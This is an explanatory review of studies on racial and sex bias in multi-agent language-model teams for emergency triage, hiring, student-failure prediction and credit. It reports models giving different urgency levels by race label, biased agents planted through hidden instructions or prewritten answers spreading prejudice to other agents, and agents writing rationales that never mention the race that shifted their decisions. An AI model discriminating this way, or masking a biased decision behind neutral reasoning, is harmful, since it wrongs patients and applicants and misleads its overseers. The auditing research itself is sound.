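According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of American emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). A patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention is level 1. One who is at high risk of deteriorating, newly confused or in severe pain is level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resources, such as blood tests or scans, the patient will need. Several means level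 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Abnormal vital signs can then move the patient to a more urgent level. The index sets no waiting times, but Peitzman, Carreras Tartak and colleagues (2023), in *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints*, note that less urgent scores can lead to longer waits, less aggressive care and worse outcomes.

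### One patient in several versions

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested how agent teams affect a racial gap in triage. They turned 120 real visits from a research database into short patient descriptions. They wrote five versions of each, four with a race or ethnicity (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian) and one without. For example, "A 47-year-old male" became "A 47-year-old Black male", and the rest of the text stayed the same.

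Each team had five copies of one model, from one of five families: Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma (a medical model), Phi-4 and Llama. Each agent chose an urgency level and made five other decisions, on tests, imaging, admission, pain relief and mental health referral. The agents gave no reasons. They first answered independently, then revised their answers in two debate rounds after reading some or all of the other agents' latest answers. In the synthesis step that followed, the model took the role of the attending physician, read the case and all five final answers, and made the team's decision.

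The debates used four communication structures: fully connected, chain, star and ring (where each agent reads its two neighbours). The synthesis step always used all five answers, so the structures differed only in how much the agents had influenced one another before that step. Wang and colleagues ran each of the 20 combinations of model and structure three times.

### The gap before and after discussion

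The models already treated the versions differently before any discussion. Changing the label from White to Black changed the urgency level in 6.2% of comparisons for Phi-4, 7.3% for Qwen3, 7.6% for Llama, 8.1% for MedGemma and 10.6% for Mistral. Each comparison used the median of the five agents' independent answers. Across all models, the Black version received the more urgent level 462 times and the White version 112 times.

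Some of these changes are noise. One Qwen3 team, for example, rated the White version of the same patient level 4 in two runs and level 3 in the third. The percentages include such changes, so they overstate the effect of the label, and the paper doesn't report how often ratings change when the files are identical. But noise should favour both versions about equally, so the four-to-one imbalance is much better evidence of a racial gap than the percentages are.

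The table shows how many index levels more urgent the Black version was on average. The range for independent answers comes from four sets of runs, one for each structure.

| Model | Independent answers | Fully connected | Ring | Chain | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.033–0.044 | 0.047 | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.031 |
| Mistral | 0.022–0.086 | 0.069 | 0.019 | 0.053 | 0.025 |
| MedGemma | 0.033–0.064 | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
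| Phi-4 | 0.014–0.031 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.042 |
| Llama | 0.047–0.061 | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.061 | 0.050 |

All 20 combinations gave the Black version more urgent triage levels on average. Of the 60 separate runs, 57 had a gap in this direction and the other three had no gap. The Hispanic and Asian versions also received more urgent levels than the White version in nearly every combination. But all of these runs used the same 120 patients, so their consistency is weak evidence of how the models would treat other patients.

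Every model also had at least one structure whose final gap matched or exceeded the gap in its agents' independent answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that each model has a structure that amplifies its bias, and that this structure varies by model. Chance could produce the same pattern, because if discussion raised or lowered each gap at random, all five models would have at least one increase among their four structures about 72% of the time.

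The first column of the table also shows that the baselines are unstable. Mistral's ranged from 0.022 to 0.086, even though no agent had yet read another's answer, so the structure could not have affected them. The average gap over all 20 combinations was 0.044 both before and after discussion. The data therefore give much stronger support to the claim that discussion preserved the gap than to the claim that particular structures enlarged it.

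In a team with one agent from each family, the gap fell from 0.044 in the independent answers to 0.017 in the final decision, which is smaller than any final gap in the table. The gap had the same direction in all three runs, so mixing models may have reduced it but didn't remove it.

### How much a fraction of a level matters

The gap is an average, and individual patients move by whole levels. In the combination with the largest gap, the fully connected Mistral team, the Black and White versions received different levels in 45 of 360 comparisons. The Black version was rated more urgent in 35 of them and the White version in 10. The difference of 25, divided by 360, gives the gap of 0.069. At the average gap of 0.044, a Black label would move about four more patients in a hundred up a level of urgency than down. The change could matter a great deal for each of them, since the handbook says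 that level 2 patients should not wait.

Nurses' triage decisions also show differences of this size, but in the opposite direction. Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage*, examined 249,829 visits to seven American emergency departments. Nurses gave Black patients less urgent levels than White patients with the same main symptom. The average difference was 0.04 levels for abdominal pain, 0.07 for chest pain and for nausea or vomiting, and 0.20 for falls. The study found no difference for shortness of breath. White patients were older on average, which explains part of the gap for falls, and among patients under 65 that gap was 0.12.

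A model biased in the opposite direction from nurses would not necessarily correct their bias. It would rate some patients as more urgent because of a label, and these might not be the patients nurses had underrated. Wang and colleagues add that unjustified urgency draws staff away from other patients and can lead to unnecessary tests and admissions.

The gap is small compared with the models' ordinary errors. On 60 cases with a reference level from the hospital data, single agents were off by 0.71 to 1.04 levels on average and matched the reference level only 35% to 44% of the time. The reference levels are also imperfect. The handbook cites studies in which users of the index assigned the right level 59% of the time.

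An audit that compared only accuracy would have missed the racial gap. The average error for the Black and White versions differed by no more than 0.044 of a level in any combination. A large difference was hardly possible, because both versions of a patient had the same reference level and the teams gave them the same answer about 92% of the time. In most models, the error was slightly lower for the Black version. The models tended to underestimate urgency, so an unjustified increase in the urgency rating sometimes brought it closer to the reference.

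### Why agreement cannot reveal the gap

A racial gap in this experiment is a difference between the decisions for two versions of one patient, but each team reads only one version. Its agents can check whether they agree with one another and whether the triage level fits the symptoms. Both versions can pass these checks and still receive different decisions. Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering" because the team's consensus looks neutral but still reflects its members' bias.

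In one case, a fully connected Qwen3 team assessed a 47-year-old man with a history of sudden cardiac arrest who had a fever two days after a medical procedure. All five agents put the White version of the patient at level 3 and did not change their answers. For the Black version, three agents chose level 2 and two chose level 3. After reading the others' answers, those two switched to level 2, which made the team's final decision unanimous.

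Each record, read alone, shows five agents agreeing on a defensible level. The two agents who switched had first put the Black version at level 3, the same level as the White version, so in this case consensus removed the only answers that would have treated the two versions equally. A simple majority vote on the first answers would also have put the Black version at level 2 and the White version at level 3, so debate did not create the difference.

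*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) examined 14,400 cases and found that agreement could come from echo chambers and concealed dissent instead of independent checking, which is another reason to distrust consensus. The study did not measure demographic gaps.

A team can't detect the gap by reaching agreement, but equal treatment doesn't require the team to compare two versions of a case. Agents that ignored the race label would treat both versions alike without knowing that a second version existed.

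Wang and colleagues propose a cross-version audit to find a gap from outside the team. The auditor runs the entire team once for each demographic version of a patient and compares the final decisions, as label-swap audits do for a single model. The audit needs a fairly large sample. If about 8% of pairs differ, as they did here, an auditor would need roughly 300 different patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.044.

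Swapping the race label already reveals the problem in the agents' independent answers, so an audit of single models could have found it. Wang and colleagues' evidence for a gap that arises only in discussion comes from a separate test for sex bias on 118 cases. In a star-shaped Qwen3 team, the gap in imaging decisions changed in ten cases between the independent answers and the first debate round, each time in favour of men. Neither the independent answers nor the final decisions showed a sex gap. The researchers call this finding exploratory, and they selected the ten cases because the gap had changed in them.

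### Why late fixes failed

Wang and colleagues tried two fixes at the synthesis step. One told the attending physician to base every decision strictly on the clinical presentation and to disregard race. The other replaced the case description with the version that did not mention race. The average gap over the 20 combinations was 0.044 with neither fix, 0.045 with the instruction and 0.044 with race removed.

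Deleting the word "Black" from the patient's description after five colleagues have chosen a triage level doesn't change the answers that the word already influenced. If all five chose level 2, an attending physician who doesn't know the patient's race has good reason to choose level 2 as well.

Reading the agents' rationales would not have exposed the problem. Wang and colleagues repeated the fully connected runs with Qwen3 and Mistral and asked every agent for a rationale. The final levels for the Black and White versions differed in 62 of 720 pairs, but none of the 1,983 rationales mentioned race. Karvonen and Marks found the same omission in a hiring model whose decisions changed with the applicant's demographic signal.

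A third fix was to warn every agent from the start that language models can rely on stereotypes, and to ask for the same decision for an otherwise identical patient of any group. The average gap rose to 0.071, and the gap grew in 17 of the 20 combinations. The warning may have drawn attention to a label that the agents would otherwise have given less weight, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

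Removing the race label before the first answer eliminated the gap in this experiment, because the Black and White versions then became the same text. Accuracy barely changed. Removing the label later did not eliminate the gap.

### An ensemble with five versions of each patient

Wang and colleagues favour a repair called a "diverse-perspective ensemble". The five agents assess the same patient, but each reads a different description, which gives the patient's race as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or doesn't state it. They debate as before, and the synthesis step then combines their answers with the description that names no race.

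For one patient, the agents reading the Black and Asian versions began at level 3, while the other three began at level 4. After two rounds, all five agreed on level 3, and the team adopted it. In two of three runs, ordinary Qwen3 teams had put the White version of this patient at level 4 and the Black version at level 3.

In fully connected teams, the gap fell by 67% to 94%, depending on the model. With Qwen3, for example, it fell from 0.047 to 0.003. But 0.047 is the difference between an ordinary team's final decisions on the Black and White versions, while 0.003 is the difference between two agents in a single ensemble after the last debate round, one of which reads the Black version and the other the White version.

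Wang and colleagues had to measure the second gap inside the team because the ensemble makes only one decision per patient, so there are no separate decisions for the Black and White versions that could be compared. The ensemble creates the same five versions whatever the patient's actual race, so the label can't affect the final decision, apart from random variation. The 67% to 94% therefore measures how far two members' answers converged, not how much fairer the treatment of actual patients would become.

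In chains, the internal gap remained in two models and widened in three, reaching 0.138 with Mistral. The researchers count this as a failed repair. However, the final decision still came from the same five versions for every patient, so disagreement between the members could make that decision less reliable but could not make it depend on the patient's race.

Wang and colleagues attribute the repair to making the comparison visible inside the team and then pooling the answers, but only the pooling clearly takes place. The agents exchange decisions without reasons, and the prompt tells them that their colleagues have assessed "the same patient". No agent reads a second version or learns that one exists. The explanation is also hard to apply to the fix that removes race at the start, which involves no comparison.

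Models seem to treat people equally when the comparison is plain. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) found that models overwhelmingly split charitable funds evenly between appeals that differed only in the claimant's name. The ties Vohra and Ravikiran saw between identical files fit this pattern, though the models may have tied them because they recognized a test. An agent that read all five versions might also treat them equally, but the ensemble does not test this.

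The ensemble was about as accurate as a team whose agents all read the description without race; in fully connected teams, their average errors differed by at most 0.022 of a level. The ensemble therefore has no demonstrated advantage when a system can delete the race label. Wang and colleagues suggest using it when other details reveal a patient's group. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, found that such indirect signals can change a model's assessment of how ill a patient is. But to use the ensemble this way, someone would have to identify those details and rewrite them for each version, which the ensemble experiment did not attempt.

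### From triage to hiring and credit

The study has substantial limitations. All 120 cases come from one emergency department source, and the main teams consist of copies of a single model. The tests cover race and binary sex separately but not in combination. The authors present their figures as descriptive estimates and rely on the figures' consistent direction. They expect the finding to hold for systems built the same way but do not claim that it holds for every clinical team.

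Part of the argument applies to any team that judges one file at a time. A hiring team reads a résumé under one name and a lending team reads an application with one address, so agreement among the agents doesn't show what the team would have decided if the name or address were different. Showing a hiring manager agent several candidates doesn't solve this, because their résumés differ in more than the name.

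Whether the gap survives discussion depends on whether the agents share a bias. In hiring, they may often share one, since *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found the same preference for women and Black candidates as many other recent audits. A screener agent with this preference could give these candidates slightly higher scores, and removing their names before the manager agent decides would be too late because the scores would already reflect the bias.

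Models' biases don't always run in the same direction, even in triage. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added single facts about race or language to children's cases and told models to ignore them. With the added facts, one version of MedGemma rated 44% of cases more urgent and 27% less urgent. Another version of the same size rated only 9% more urgent and 31% less urgent. If two such models worked in one team, their biases could partly offset each other, which can't happen with copies of one model.

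The repairs would also be harder to make in hiring and lending. In the triage cases, the researchers changed race by adding one word. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) concerns demographic bias from subtle sociocultural markers that remain in anonymized résumés, and swapping the name would leave those markers in place. In Agarwal and colleagues' mortgage audit, the signal was the neighbourhood. An ensemble for that task would need versions of each application with different neighbourhoods, and the lender would first have to decide which facts about a neighbourhood, such as local incomes or property values, may legitimately affect a loan.

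## How one biased agent affects the others

The agents in a triage team shared a bias, so agreement among them couldn't remove it. In other teams, one agent may treat groups differently while the rest treat them roughly alike. The other agents could then correct that agent or follow it.

An agent can become biased by reading a skewed document. In Li and colleagues' visa test, the first agent changed its scores after reading one sentence about young achievers. An agent may also run on a different model from the other agents and have that model's bias. Ganesh and colleagues also mention bias from a prejudiced human on the panel and from mistakes that happen to fall on one group. Wu and colleagues warn that an outsider might tamper with an agent's instructions, the documents it retrieves or the descriptions of its tools.

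Researchers bias an agent deliberately so that they know where the bias started. Ganesh et al. and Wu et al. gave agents hidden instructions to favour a group. If this had little effect on the other agents, they may have resisted the bias, or the instructed agent may have ignored its instructions. Chataigner et al. avoided this ambiguity by replacing an agent's answer with a prewritten biased one.

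### A hiring panel with a temporary bias

On Ganesh and colleagues' hiring panel, four evaluators discussed each résumé for five rounds. For two of those rounds, one evaluator favoured some ethnic groups and one sex, based on stereotypes about the occupation, before returning to its ordinary instructions. It gave only professional reasons for its scores, so the other three had no obvious sign of its prejudice.

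The 200 résumés came from 40 occupations, with five job descriptions for each. Their 40 variants signalled ethnicity and sex through languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. For example, one applicant had captained a lacrosse team and another a basketball team. The researchers also made every candidate borderline, with too little experience, one missing skill and a most recent job in a different industry. This gives a biased evaluator plenty of room to interpret the evidence unfavourably.

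In all the models tested, the bias spread to the rest of the panel and remained in its scores after the biased instructions were gone. Ganesh and colleagues plot the score gap but don't state its size, so their evidence that the bias persists is clearer than their evidence of how much an applicant would lose. The panel only scores applicants, and the gap would change a hiring decision only for those near the cutoff.

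They explain the result with three measures of how a panel's scores change:

- Conformity means that the variance of the evaluators' scores falls from one round to the next. If scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 become 3, 3, 4 and 4, the variance falls from 1.25 to 0.25, although the average stays at 3.5.
- Polarization, as before, means that the average moves closer to an end of the scale.
- Inertia means that the average changes less from one round to the next than it did previously. An average that goes from 3.0 to 3.4 and then to 3.5 shows inertia, because it moves by 0.4 and then by 0.1.

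Conformity, polarization and inertia all appeared even when no evaluator was biased. Across the paper's hiring, coding and peer-review tasks, the variance fell to about half or less in most settings, and the last change in the average was less than about a fifth of the first. Polarization was weakest in hiring. On this account, conformity spreads one evaluator's bias to the others, and inertia then keeps the panel from correcting it.

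A gap in scores can outlast the bias that caused it. Suppose all four evaluators would normally give both versions of a résumé 3.5. In the first round, the biased evaluator gives one version 2.5, which lowers that version's average to 3.25. In the second round, the other three move halfway towards that average, to 3.375, while the biased evaluator stays at 2.5. The average falls to 3.16. Suppose the bias then ends. If the evaluators keep moving towards their own average, they converge on 3.16, and the gap of 0.34 between the two versions never closes. If each instead gives equal weight to the panel's last average and a fresh reading of the résumé, the gap halves every round and is about 0.04 by the fifth.

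The persistence in the experiment suggests that the evaluators didn't fully return to the file. Timing also mattered, at least in Qwen3-30B, the only model used to test it. A longer period of bias left a larger gap, and early bias affected the final scores far more than late bias. But Qwen3-30B converged more strongly than the other models, so timing may matter less in those models.

The bias spread even when the four evaluators used different models, no matter which evaluator was biased. This was a stricter test of diversity than the mixed triage team, which was meant to dilute biases the models already had. A model with no bias of its own against an applicant may still accept another agent's professional-sounding objection.

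### One biased agent in a prediction pipeline

In Wu and colleagues' experiment on student failure, the measure of bias is called Favor Bias Strength. It compares predictions for the same students with and without the hidden instructions:

FBS = (b₁ − r₁) + (r₂ − b₂)

Here b is a group's predicted failure rate without the instructions and r is its rate with them. Group 1 is the favoured group and group 2 is the other. If women's predicted failure rate falls from 40% to 34% and men's rises from 40% to 43%, the score is 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09. A system can score zero and still have a large gap between men and women, because the score excludes any gap that existed before the instructions.

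The study compares three pipelines. The simplest has one prediction agent. In the next, an explanation agent first summarizes patterns in the data for the prediction agent. The full pipeline adds a conventional statistical model and a judge. If the prediction agent and the statistical model make the same prediction about whether a student will fail, the system uses the statistical model's estimate. Otherwise, the judge decides.

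The two-agent pipeline gives the most direct evidence that one agent can bias another. When only the explanation agent had instructions to favour women, the prediction agent could pick up the bias only from the explanation agent's summary. The predictions still shifted by 0.228 with Gemini 3 and by 0.145 with Qwen3.6 Plus. With the other three models, the shift was too small to distinguish from chance.

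In the full pipeline, only Gemini 3 clearly amplified the agents' separate biases. The table gives the figures for all five models on the mathematics data, with instructions that favour women.

| Model | Explanation agent | Prediction agent | Judge | Sum of the three | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.055 | 0.053 | 0.076 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
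| Gemini 3 | 0.103 | 0.077 | 0.008 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.040 | 0.065 | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.087 | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.194 | 0.143 |

If the errors in the four estimates are independent, Gemini's excess of 0.178 is about five standard errors, and the other differences are all less than 1.5. The agents made predictions for only about 79 of the 395 students, so small shifts are hard to measure.

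Gemini's excess also shrank on the second dataset, which covers 649 students of Portuguese. There, its separate effects summed to 0.113 and the joint effect was 0.140, a difference well within the margin of error. The paper's strongest evidence that biased agents reinforce one another therefore comes from one model on one dataset.

In this pipeline, a biased prediction agent could plausibly reinforce a biased judge by creating more disagreements for it to settle. Suppose the prediction agent and the statistical model disagree about 10 women. A biased judge working with unbiased colleagues can change only those 10 verdicts. A biased prediction agent might create 30 more disagreements, but an unbiased judge could accept the statistical model's prediction in most of them. If both agents are biased, the judge could influence 40 verdicts instead of 10. Wu and colleagues report that disagreements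 became more common when all the agents were biased.

The statistical model and judge protected well against a single biased prediction agent. Averaged over the five language models, they cut its effect by 74%, from 0.205 in the two-agent pipeline to 0.054. Gemini accounts for much of that figure. The reduction was 84% for Gemini but only 30% for Claude, and the five models' percentage reductions average 64%.

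Wu and colleagues attribute the reduction to cases where the prediction agent and the statistical model agree, because the system then uses the statistical model's estimate. But in those cases the pass-or-fail verdict is the same whichever estimate the system uses, so the protection for verdicts must come from disagreements in which the judge sides with the statistical model.

This also explains why the protection weakens when the judge is biased. When every language model agent was biased, the average effect was 0.225 in the two-agent pipeline and 0.157 in the full one, only 30% lower. The measure leaves out pre-existing gaps, so a statistical model that had learned a gender gap from past data would still count as protection.

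Susceptibility also depended on which group the instructions favoured. In the single-agent pipeline, instructions to favour women had a larger effect than instructions to favour men on the mathematics data (0.246 against 0.095), but a smaller effect on the Portuguese data (0.059 against 0.159). A test whose instructions favour only one group could therefore miss most of a system's susceptibility.

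### A planted answer in five communication structures

Chataigner and colleagues planted the same biased answer at different places in a team of five agents. The team judged 1,000 records from each of three datasets, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, will reoffend within two years, or will return to hospital within 30 days, depending on the dataset. The planted answer was always "true" for men and "false" for women, with an openly sexist reason. Each sample had equal numbers of men and women, and half the labels in each group were true, so the stereotype did not help predict the correct label.

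Every team ran both with and without the planted answer. Decision divergence is the share of decisions that changed between the two conditions. Bias adoption is the share that changed to match the planted answer minus the share that changed away from it. If 20 of 100 decisions change, 14 towards the planted answer and 6 away from it, divergence is 20% and adoption is 8%.

Chains and cycles were generally affected the most, and fully connected and mesh teams the least. With Qwen3-8B, the most susceptible model, a planted answer in a chain increased the gap between men's and women's true positive rates by as much as 0.70. The largest increase in a fully connected team was 0.25, with four of the five answers planted.

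The biased agent's position in the network mattered as much as the network's structure. In a star of five Qwen3-8B agents, planting an answer in the central agent changed about 27% of the other agents' decisions and 22% of its own final decisions. Planting answers in one, two or three of the outer agents changed almost nothing, but doing so in all four changed about 13.5% of final decisions. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant also has a star structure, so a biased supervisor agent may be a bigger concern than a biased sourcing agent. However, the agents in the experiment all did the same job, while LinkedIn's do different ones.

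In chains, a planted answer usually had a larger effect when it came later, apparently because fewer intermediate agents had a chance to weaken it. With Gemma-4-26B, a planted answer from the first agent changed 17% of later decisions on average, while one from the fourth agent changed 30% of the fifth agent's decisions.

The cycle produced an odd exception with Qwen3-8B. The first agent, which also makes the final decision, changed about 14% of its decisions when the planted answer came directly from the fifth agent, but 28% when the answer came from the fourth agent and passed through the fifth. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that agents easily recognize and reject openly sexist reasons, but that an intermediate agent's paraphrase may hide the sexism. If so, tests with blatant prejudice could underestimate the influence of politely worded prejudice, like the professional objections on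 Ganesh and colleagues' panel.

In a sample of income predictions that agents had changed to match the stereotype, the agents dismissed a woman's education or investment gains as insufficient evidence of a high income, although they had accepted the same evidence before. For men, they accepted evidence they had previously found too weak. Some agents reversed their prediction even though they wrote that sex should not affect it.

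The researchers sort the responses into four types:

| Type | Divergence | Adoption | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitive | Low | Near zero | Gemma-4-26B in fully connected and mesh teams |
| Sensitive but undirected | High | Near zero | Gemma-4-12B in chains and cycles |
| Bias-adopting | High | Positive | Qwen3-8B |
| Bias-counteracting | High | Negative | Gemma-4-26B in chains and cycles |

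Gemma-4-26B appears under two types, so a type describes how a model behaves in a particular structure rather than a fixed trait of the model. The types are also hard to assign to models with a high noise floor. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, changed so many decisions from run to run that most of its divergence can't be attributed to the planted answer.

In a control experiment, the researchers planted arbitrary decisions justified by education, criminal record or medical history, to separate the effect of prejudice from that of any strange answer. Qwen3-8B often changed more decisions than it did after the sexist answers, but the changes no longer favoured the stereotype, so the number of changed decisions alone is weak evidence of discrimination.

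In chains of Gemma-4-12B agents, a planted answer changed up to 20% of final decisions but barely moved the gap in true positive rates, because the changes largely cancelled out between groups. An audit that measured only this gap would have missed those changed decisions. The figures also average over tasks in which a prediction of "true" can be favourable, as for income, or unfavourable, as for reoffending. They therefore show how a stereotype spreads, but not which sex benefits overall.

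### Why studies disagree about structure

According to Chataigner and colleagues, dense connections protect a team. Several other studies reach the opposite conclusion or find no stable ranking.

| Study | Source of the bias | What the study measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chataigner and colleagues | Planted answers | Decisions that change | Chains and cycles most affected, fully connected and mesh teams least |
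| Nguyen and colleagues | Agents speaking for rival groups | Conversations in which no agent ends with a stereotype | 0.818 when fully connected and 0.869 in a chain (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Li and colleagues | The models' own leanings | Certainty about one candidate | Full connection often the most lopsided |
| Wang and colleagues (triage) | A race label | Racial gap in urgency | The worst structure differs by model |

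Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Nguyen and colleagues count a conversation as a failure if even one agent ends with a stereotyped answer. Chataigner and colleagues use a majority vote for the final decision in fully connected teams, so one or two stereotyped answers out of five don't change it.

These two rules can rank the same teams in opposite orders. Suppose one of five agents is biased and stays biased, and every agent that reads its answer has a 10% chance of adopting it. In a fully connected team, all four other agents read the answer, and the chance that at least one adopts it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The biased answer wins the vote if at least two of them adopt it, which has a 5% chance of happening. In a chain with the biased agent in fourth place, only the fifth agent reads the answer, so the chance that another agent adopts it is 10%. Because the fifth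 agent decides alone, the biased answer also has a 10% chance of becoming the final decision.

| | Fully connected | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| At least one other agent adopts the bias | 34% | 10% |
| The final decision follows the bias | 5% | 10% |

The fully connected team does more than three times worse than the chain on the first measure, but twice as well on the second, the chance of a biased final decision. If agents are easier to persuade, so that the chance of adoption exceeds about 23%, the fully connected team's final decision also becomes more likely to be biased than the chain's. The safest structure may therefore depend on how easily the model is persuaded.

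In these experiments, procedure also varies with structure. Chataigner and colleagues' fully connected agents answer alone before revising, whereas all but the first agent in a chain read another answer before giving their own. The chain might do much better if its agents first recorded an independent answer. The cycle offers some evidence for this. Its first agent answers alone and later makes the final decision, and it changed fewer decisions than the last agent in a chain.

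Li and colleagues planted no bias and measured certainty, so their result has a different source. Their largest ratio also came after four passes through the fully connected team. After one pass, GPT-4o-mini's ratio was almost the same as in a chain, and DeepSeek-R1's was much lower (1.07, against 1.42 in a chain).

In the triage study, the racial gap grew in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and structure, even though agreement rose in 16. Averaged over the five models, the final gap ranged from 0.037 levels in stars to 0.051 in chains, too small a difference to rank the structures.

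The two main figures in a fifth study, *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026), aren't comparable, so they don't show that denser networks spread more bias, as they appear to. The study measured how three copies of DeepSeek passed on a preference for a style of reasoning, with no demographic groups involved. For a chain, Liu multiplies the strengths of the links, so each link with a strength below 1 lowers the score. For a fully connected team, Liu uses the spectral radius, roughly the factor by which mutual influence multiplies a preference each round. The formula gives every agent an influence of 1 on itself, so any influence from others puts the score above 1. If every link had a strength of 0.2, the chain would score 0.04 and the fully connected team 1.4, even though each agent was equally easy to influence in both. A separate measure did show the fully connected agents concentrating on fewer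 styles, but only slightly.

How long the bias lasts may also matter. One biased evaluator shifted Ganesh and colleagues' hiring panel, but one planted answer barely moved Chataigner and colleagues' teams, although both groups were fully connected. The evaluator could influence the panel over two rounds rather than through a single answer, disguised its prejudice and judged borderline candidates. An average score also reflects small shifts that would not change the result of a vote. Any of these differences could explain the contrast, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

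Agents with fixed opinions can shift the opinions of others even in a large, dense network. Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, had 50 Llama 3.2 agents discuss public policy for ten rounds, with each agent reading all the others. Opinions ranged from −2 to +2, and some agents were fixed at +2. On AI regulation, the other agents' average opinion rose by 0.25 with two fixed agents and by 1.20 with six. In a standard mathematical model of opinion averaging, six fixed agents produced a rise of only 0.37.

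The other three topics are harder to interpret because opinions there rose by 0.66 to 0.78 with no fixed agents. On climate policy, adding two fixed agents reduced the rise from 0.77 to 0.61. Because Berjawi and colleagues measured opinions about policy rather than decisions about people, their results are evidence about how easily agents yield to a persistent minority, and only indirectly about gaps between groups.

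Nguyen and colleagues studied something closer to group bias by giving randomly chosen members of teams of up to 16 agents hidden instructions to favour or disfavour certain groups. Teams of Llama 3.1 8B produced noticeably more stereotyped conversations when only two of 16 members were biased, while GPT-4o-mini teams remained fairly stable. But under the any-agent rule, a conversation counts as a failure if even one biased member keeps its stereotype, even if it persuades nobody. The increase for Llama may therefore partly reflect how readily the chosen agents followed their instructions.

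## Biases that arise from repeated decisions and large populations

In the experiments with biased agents, the bias existed before the discussion began, in a hidden instruction, a planted answer or the model's training. A gap can also open between groups the model has learned nothing about. This can happen when one agent makes many decisions and generalizes too quickly from its first results, or when many agents earn rewards for agreeing with one another.

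### Forty hires from four invented groups

*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. The model plays a consultant in a fictional city whose residents come from four villages, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, one applicant from each village competes for a single job. The model picks an applicant, immediately learns whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if it did. Its prompt includes the earlier rounds. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model isn't told this.

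The vacancies come equally from four classes of job, defined by how warm and how competent people expect the workers to be. Doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors are each in a different class.

A player of this game has to choose between exploring, such as trying a Reku as a doctor to find out how Rekus do, and exploiting, such as hiring another Tufa because the last one did well. When nine hires in ten succeed, exploiting looks right almost every time. Suppose a player keeps hiring from the same village for a class of job until someone fails. If the class has ten vacancies, that village fills all ten 39% of the time (0.9⁹), and the player learns nothing about the other three villages.

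The player can't raise their average score by hiring differently. Any way of dividing the jobs yields 36 successes on average, so a player who reserves medical jobs for Tufas does as well as one who hires at random.

### The stratification index

Wu, Liu and colleagues measure the result with a stratification index, which shows how far each group's hires are concentrated in particular classes of job. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of a group's hires that fall in the four classes, the entropy is

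H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

The index subtracts the groups' average entropy from 2 bits, the entropy of an even spread over four classes, and averages the result over repeated games. It runs from 0, when every group's hires are spread evenly, to 2, when each group's hires are all in a single class.

A group with 7 hires in one class and 1 in each of the other three has an entropy of 0.36 + 3 × 0.33, or about 1.36 bits, so it contributes about 0.64 to the index. If all four groups have this pattern, each with a different main class, the index for the game is also 0.64.

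In that game every village gets 10 of the 40 jobs, so the overall selection rates are equal and an audit of total hires would find no disparity. But one village fills 7 of the 10 vacancies for doctors and similar jobs, while each of the others fills 1. The selection-rate ratio for those jobs is 0.14, far below the four-fifths threshold.

The index can also miss the exclusion of whole villages. An agent that hired only Tufas would spread them evenly over the four classes, which counts as no stratification even though the agent hired nobody from the other villages.

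### People, older models and newer models

Random hiring gave an index of 0.25 rather than zero because about ten hires per group rarely fall evenly into four classes. Human players averaged 0.84, and the frontier models of the time averaged 1.39. For comparison, a group with nine hires in one class and one in another has an index of 1.53. OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 1.79 when it answered without written reasoning. The lowest frontier result was 0.89, for Qwen 2.5 72B with step-by-step reasoning.

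Newer and larger models stratified more within every family tested. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, which scored at about the level of random hiring. Haiku may have made little use of the results it saw. Models that did better on BBQ, the benchmark of stereotyped questions, also tended to stratify more in the hiring game, so a good score on single questions doesn't show that a model will avoid a bias that develops over 40 decisions.

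Two findings suggest that most of these biases arose during the games. The jobs each group ended up in varied from game to game, about as much for the models as for people. The researchers also had models fill single vacancies with no history and pooled 400 choices for each model and prompt. The index was between 0.03 and 0.23, which they describe as well below the random baseline.

But that baseline comes from games of 40 hires, and 400 independent random hires would give about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 without written reasoning had the highest value, 0.23, and its job assignments also varied least between games. Some of its stratification may have started from a slight association between the invented names and certain jobs.

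With real groups, inherited stereotypes mostly determined which group got which job. The researchers replaced the villages with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and used jobs stereotypically associated with each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again stratified heavily, with indices from 1.21 to 1.52, but the pattern was much the same in every game. Since nine in ten hires succeed, almost any stereotype the model starts with will appear to be confirmed.

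The effect also appeared in two variants that involved neither hiring nor points. In one, models placed refugees from four groups, named after very small indigenous peoples, in Canadian cities. In the other, they assigned conscripts from four clans to military branches. The average index was 1.13 for refugees and 1.26 for conscripts.

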